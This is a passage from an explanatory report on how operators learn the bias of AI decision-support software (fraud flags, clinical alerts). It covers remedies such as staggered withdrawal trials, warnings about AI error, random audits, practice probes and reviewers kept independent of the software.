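For group A, the immediate and habituation effects are 4 percentage points each, the global effect is 8 and the skilling effect is 5. For both groups together, the skilling effect is zero. Former users are three times as likely to accuse an honest claimant from A as one from B, but a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that the software had no lasting effect.

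### A trial that takes the software away in stages

In Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design, researchers randomly assign some operators to have the software throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it on different dates, and the rest begin with it and lose it on different dates. At each date, researchers can compare people who have just lost the software with people who have not yet had it.

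The formula for the skilling effect uses only decisions made in the period when people lose the software. But those people work without it until the trial ends, so researchers can keep comparing them with people who never had it to see whether the difference fades.

A common alternative is to switch the software on or off at random for each case, as 52 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review did. But an operator carries what she has learned from one case to the next, which can bias her decisions even when the software is off. In the benefits example, if occasional use taught her as much as constant use, such a trial would compare 18% with 15% for group A and put the harm at 3 points instead of 8.

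A trial that switches alerts on and off case by case can mislead even if the alerts don't affect how people work without them. A doctor who gets alerts for half her patients will tire of them more slowly than one who gets them for all, so the trial will make the alerts look more useful than they would be if used for every patient. If people instead come to follow a fairly accurate algorithm more closely over time, the trial will understate its benefit.

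The review counted 51 trials that dealt with changing behaviour or carry-over, but this count is uncertain. One person and an AI tool did the review, and the person overturned the tool's answer on this point for 36 trials. Most trials were too short to show much about the effects of months of alerts, since the median number of decisions per person was 28.

The main drawback of the staggered design is that it needs many operators. With 20 operators and five periods, Wang and Baiocchi's formula assigns only one or two people to lose the software on each date. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 operators to estimate the global effect better than case-by-case switching when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. The median trial had 89 operators. However, case-by-case switching cannot measure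 carry-over without strong assumptions about how people change.

A benefits agency could run such a trial across its offices. It should assign whole offices instead of individuals, because colleagues talk about the software. Every month, all operators would judge some test claims without alerts or feedback. Investigators would already have established which of these were fraudulent, and half would come from each group. For each group, the researchers would record the share of frauds caught and of honest claims wrongly accused, and from those calculate the operators' thresholds (c) and their ability to tell fraud from honesty (d′). The carry-over of skew is then

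(c for A − c for B, former users) − (c for A − c for B, people who never had it)

A negative result would mean that former users had come to require less evidence against A, relative to B. To reliably distinguish a 15% error rate from a 10% one, the researchers would need roughly 700 judgments of honest claims from A in each set of operators. In practice they would need more, because one person's judgments are correlated.

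The agency should scatter the test claims through ordinary work. People's thresholds may depend on the last few dozen cases they saw, so a long run of test claims with plenty of fraud could shift the thresholds the trial is meant to measure. The software can score every test claim, as long as the scores stay hidden, so that researchers can check whether operators make the same errors as the software. If the agency already knows that the software is skewed, it should run the whole trial on closed claims, so that nobody can lose a benefit.

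### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest remedy is to tell operators that the system can be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested this in 2026 with their earlier tissue task, in which the AI always mislabelled one kind of sample.

Of the 175 students in the first experiment, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people online, compared no warning with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated this comparison with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI.

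| Errors on the critical samples | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

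(For Experiment 2, the figures average two versions of the task.)

Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their errors while the AI was on, though the difference from the group given no information was significant only in the second half of that phase. After the AI was turned off, the groups in Experiment 1 did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute recommend stating error rates instead of accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly in either phase.

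In Experiment 3, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After it was turned off, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced carry-over. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The gap was 9 percentage points, with a margin of error from about zero to 18.

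The three experiments are more convincing together. After the AI was switched off, warned people had error rates 12, 14 and 9 points lower than unwarned people. A rough pooling gives a reduction of about 12 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 17. Warnings therefore probably reduce carry-over, but Experiment 3 suggests that some remains.

Warnings did not stop the bias from spreading. In all three experiments, warned and unwarned people were about equally likely to give evenly mixed samples the label that matched the AI's mistake. In Experiment 3, both groups did so more often than people who had never worked with the AI.

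A likely reason for these limits is that the warnings did not identify which samples the AI got wrong. An operator who knows that one alert in five is wrong still has to work out which one. In Experiment 1, people with no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% against a true rate of 17%, but they copied its mistakes most.

Warnings cost almost nothing, but they can backfire. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning that it might be biased. Vicente and Matute's own participants read the warning only once, minutes before the task. An operator who sees the same sentence every morning for a year may stop reading it, as clinicians do with repeated alerts.

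### Showing operators what the software passed over

A warning doesn't help the operator in the benefits office correct her count of frauds, because she still sees only the claims the software flagged. One remedy is to add randomly chosen unflagged claims to her queue. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) works out the statistics of such a scheme for AI systems that check other AI systems. If each unflagged case has a fixed chance of review, no kind of case is systematically excluded, however badly the checker performs. But the reviewed cases are still not a representative sample, so anyone estimating a rate from them has to correct for how they were chosen.

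The correction is to count each flagged case once and each randomly chosen case 1/ρ times. If the benefits office reviews a random 10% of unflagged claims, ρ is 0.1 and each of those claims counts ten times.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims she reviews | 135 | 67.5 |
| Frauds she confirms among them | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged claims she reviews | 86.5 | 93 |
| Frauds she finds among them | 1 | 3 |
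| Frauds she can remember | 41 | 23 |
| Estimated total (each unflagged fraud counts ten times) | 50 | 50 |

She would still recall almost twice as many frauds in A, so adding random claims and leaving her to draw her own conclusions would probably change little. The office would have to mark the random claims as random, keep the tallies itself and show her the corrected totals.

The reviewer would also have to check about 180 extra claims, nearly doubling her work, to find four more frauds. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar result in hiring. Reviewing 5% of decisions at random found 6% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing the 5% that an algorithm rated as most affected by bias found 55%.

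That makes targeted review much better for finding people to compensate but worse for correcting beliefs, because the targeting algorithm produces another selected sample with its own errors. An office that wants to do both could target most of its reviews and choose a small share at random, pooling the random results over many weeks because one batch is too small.

An easier compromise is to choose cases from the whole range of scores. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool for sorting job applications that used to suggest the ones it scored with the least certainty. After an audit, its makers changed it to rotate through four bands of scores, showing the two middle bands twice as often as the top and bottom ones. They advise reviewers to label a couple of dozen applications from across the range and then stop. Reviewers will then see some applications that the software ranks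 low, but the mix still differs from the full pool, so they cannot read the true rates directly from it.

The office could also display the software's sensitivity for each group. A screen might show that the software finds 8 in 10 frauds in A and 4 in 10 in B, and that the estimated totals are therefore equal. Showing the totals seems wiser than asking operators to calculate them. The case for this display rests on arithmetic, and Fiedler's experiments suggest that operators may keep their old beliefs even after seeing the totals.

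Errors in the audit also carry over to the display. If the audit were done by reviewers who had learned from the software, they might estimate its sensitivity at 90% for A and 60% for B, as in the earlier example. The screen would then show 44 frauds in A and 33 in B, and operators would have an official reason to keep believing that A is worse.

### Resetting thresholds with frequent targets

Even an operator with correct beliefs may keep requiring different amounts of evidence for each group. Practice with feedback on cases where the problem is common can change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among Ls. The students searched 250 ordinary displays without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. In one condition, they also searched 50 extra displays with feedback. These came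 either in a burst halfway through, with a T in half of them, or scattered throughout, with a T in all of them. Both versions raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, without a detectable rise in false alarms.

In a later experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. With an 80–20 split between the letters, detection of the frequent letter rose from 71% to 79% in one experiment. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could have been chance.

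If an agency tries to correct for skewed alerts with practice cases built from past alerts, most of those cases will be frauds of the kind the software found in A, and operators may get better at spotting only that kind. The practice set also needs to include the kinds of fraud the software missed in B, but the agency may know little about them until it has reviewed some unflagged claims.

The extra displays may not have worked by changing thresholds, either. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at shapes resembling the frequent letter, and false alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to measure thresholds properly. Earlier work by Wolfe provides better evidence of a change in threshold. In that work, a burst of frequent targets with feedback made people accept weaker evidence, and they continued to do so when targets became rare again.

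Telling operators how each ordinary case ended could lead them to require more evidence if most cases turn out to be harmless. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People required much more evidence when targets were rare (a standardised effect of 1.8), and the shift was larger by about 1.0 in experiments that gave feedback after every answer. The size of this difference is uncertain because Caruso and colleagues compared separate experiments, could use fewer than half of the eligible results and found signs of publication bias.

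Bursts could also make operators too suspicious. If half the claims in a burst are fraudulent, operators may afterwards accept weaker evidence against everybody, including honest claimants. An agency that mainly wants equal treatment could use a burst with the same share of fraud in both groups and measure false accusations as well as frauds caught. Using bursts to bring two groups' thresholds together is still a proposal.

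Airports already do something similar. Their screening systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener at once when she finds one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, but the system's performance data are classified. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Test cases may still be useful, since double screening is already a safeguard, and they may cost less than a second reader. The extra displays in Becker's study added 20% to the work.

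### Sending fewer alerts without missing more emergencies

Operators who dismiss alerts need a different remedy, because more practice will not make an unreliable alarm worth answering. The obvious step is to reduce false alarms, either by improving the system or by raising the threshold for an alert. The children's hospital that removed irrelevant alerts provides only weak evidence that this makes staff more attentive.

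A higher cut-off misses more emergencies. In the earlier hospital example, the monitor flagged 40 of 50 emergencies among older patients and gave false alarms on 285 of 950 safe days. Suppose the hospital raises the cut-off for older patients until false alarms fall to 95, the number for younger patients. If the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would flag only about 27 of the 50 emergencies. Precision would rise from 12% to 22%, still below the 30% for younger patients.

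Whether that helps depends on how the nurse responds to alerts. If she checks every one, 13 more patients in danger go unflagged. If she responds only as often as the alerts are correct, she reaches about 6 of the flagged emergencies instead of about 5, with fewer trips. Because the change would do more harm with an attentive nurse than good with a tired one, a hospital should measure how staff respond before it changes the cut-off. A more accurate monitor would avoid the choice, but the hospital may have to wait for one.

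Wang and Baiocchi suggest that if a tool's benefit fades with use, it could show its advice only on decisions where people are most likely to find it helpful. They did not test this, and it could create a new skew. If the helpful cases come mostly from one group, operators will mostly see alerts about that group.

### Judging before the alert, and staying away from it

Operators can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's, since the order in which people see information affects their conclusions. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of shopping, AI summaries swayed product ratings more when people saw them before other customers' reviews than after.

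But judging first does not remove the machine's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who made one estimate alone and then another with AI advice. In the second, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first answer than to the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. An office that adds this step without allowing time for it may therefore get little benefit.

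Having operators judge each case before they see the alert does more to stop them following the alert than to stop them learning its bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged the faces first and still drifted towards the AI's bias. In the tissue task, practising without the AI beforehand did not protect people either.

Recording operators' judgments before each alert also lets an employer track how those judgments change. If they increasingly match the machine's errors for one group, that is an early sign that operators are learning from it, though the employer would still need a comparison with people who never used the machine to be sure of the cause. Patients may also prefer that doctors judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading about imaginary consultations were averse to AI that helped with diagnosis, but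 not if the doctor had reached an independent view first.

An operator can't judge a claim before learning whether the system flagged it if her queue contains only flagged claims. The office would have to mix in random unflagged claims and leave them unmarked until she had recorded her judgment.

The other way to keep judgments independent is to have some reviewers who never see the system's output. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, points out that a human who settles disagreements between two readers can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them. Reviewers kept away from the system could audit it and take over if it fails.

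Unexposed reviewers have to be kept strictly separate from the model, because the nurse practitioner in Toronto learned to anticipate one that was running only in a silent trial. They should not see scores, train on cases that exposed colleagues labelled, or rely on those colleagues' accounts of where the problems are. They also have to work without the software's help, which may make them slower and less accurate. A small office may not have enough staff for this, and nobody knows how long a former user would have to stop using the software to count as independent.

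A large office might need only a few such reviewers. They and the regular operators could judge the same random sample of claims without seeing alerts, and the office could investigate the claims on which the two groups disagree. If the operators kept missing fraud in B that the reviewers found, the office would have a reason to retrain them before withdrawing the software.
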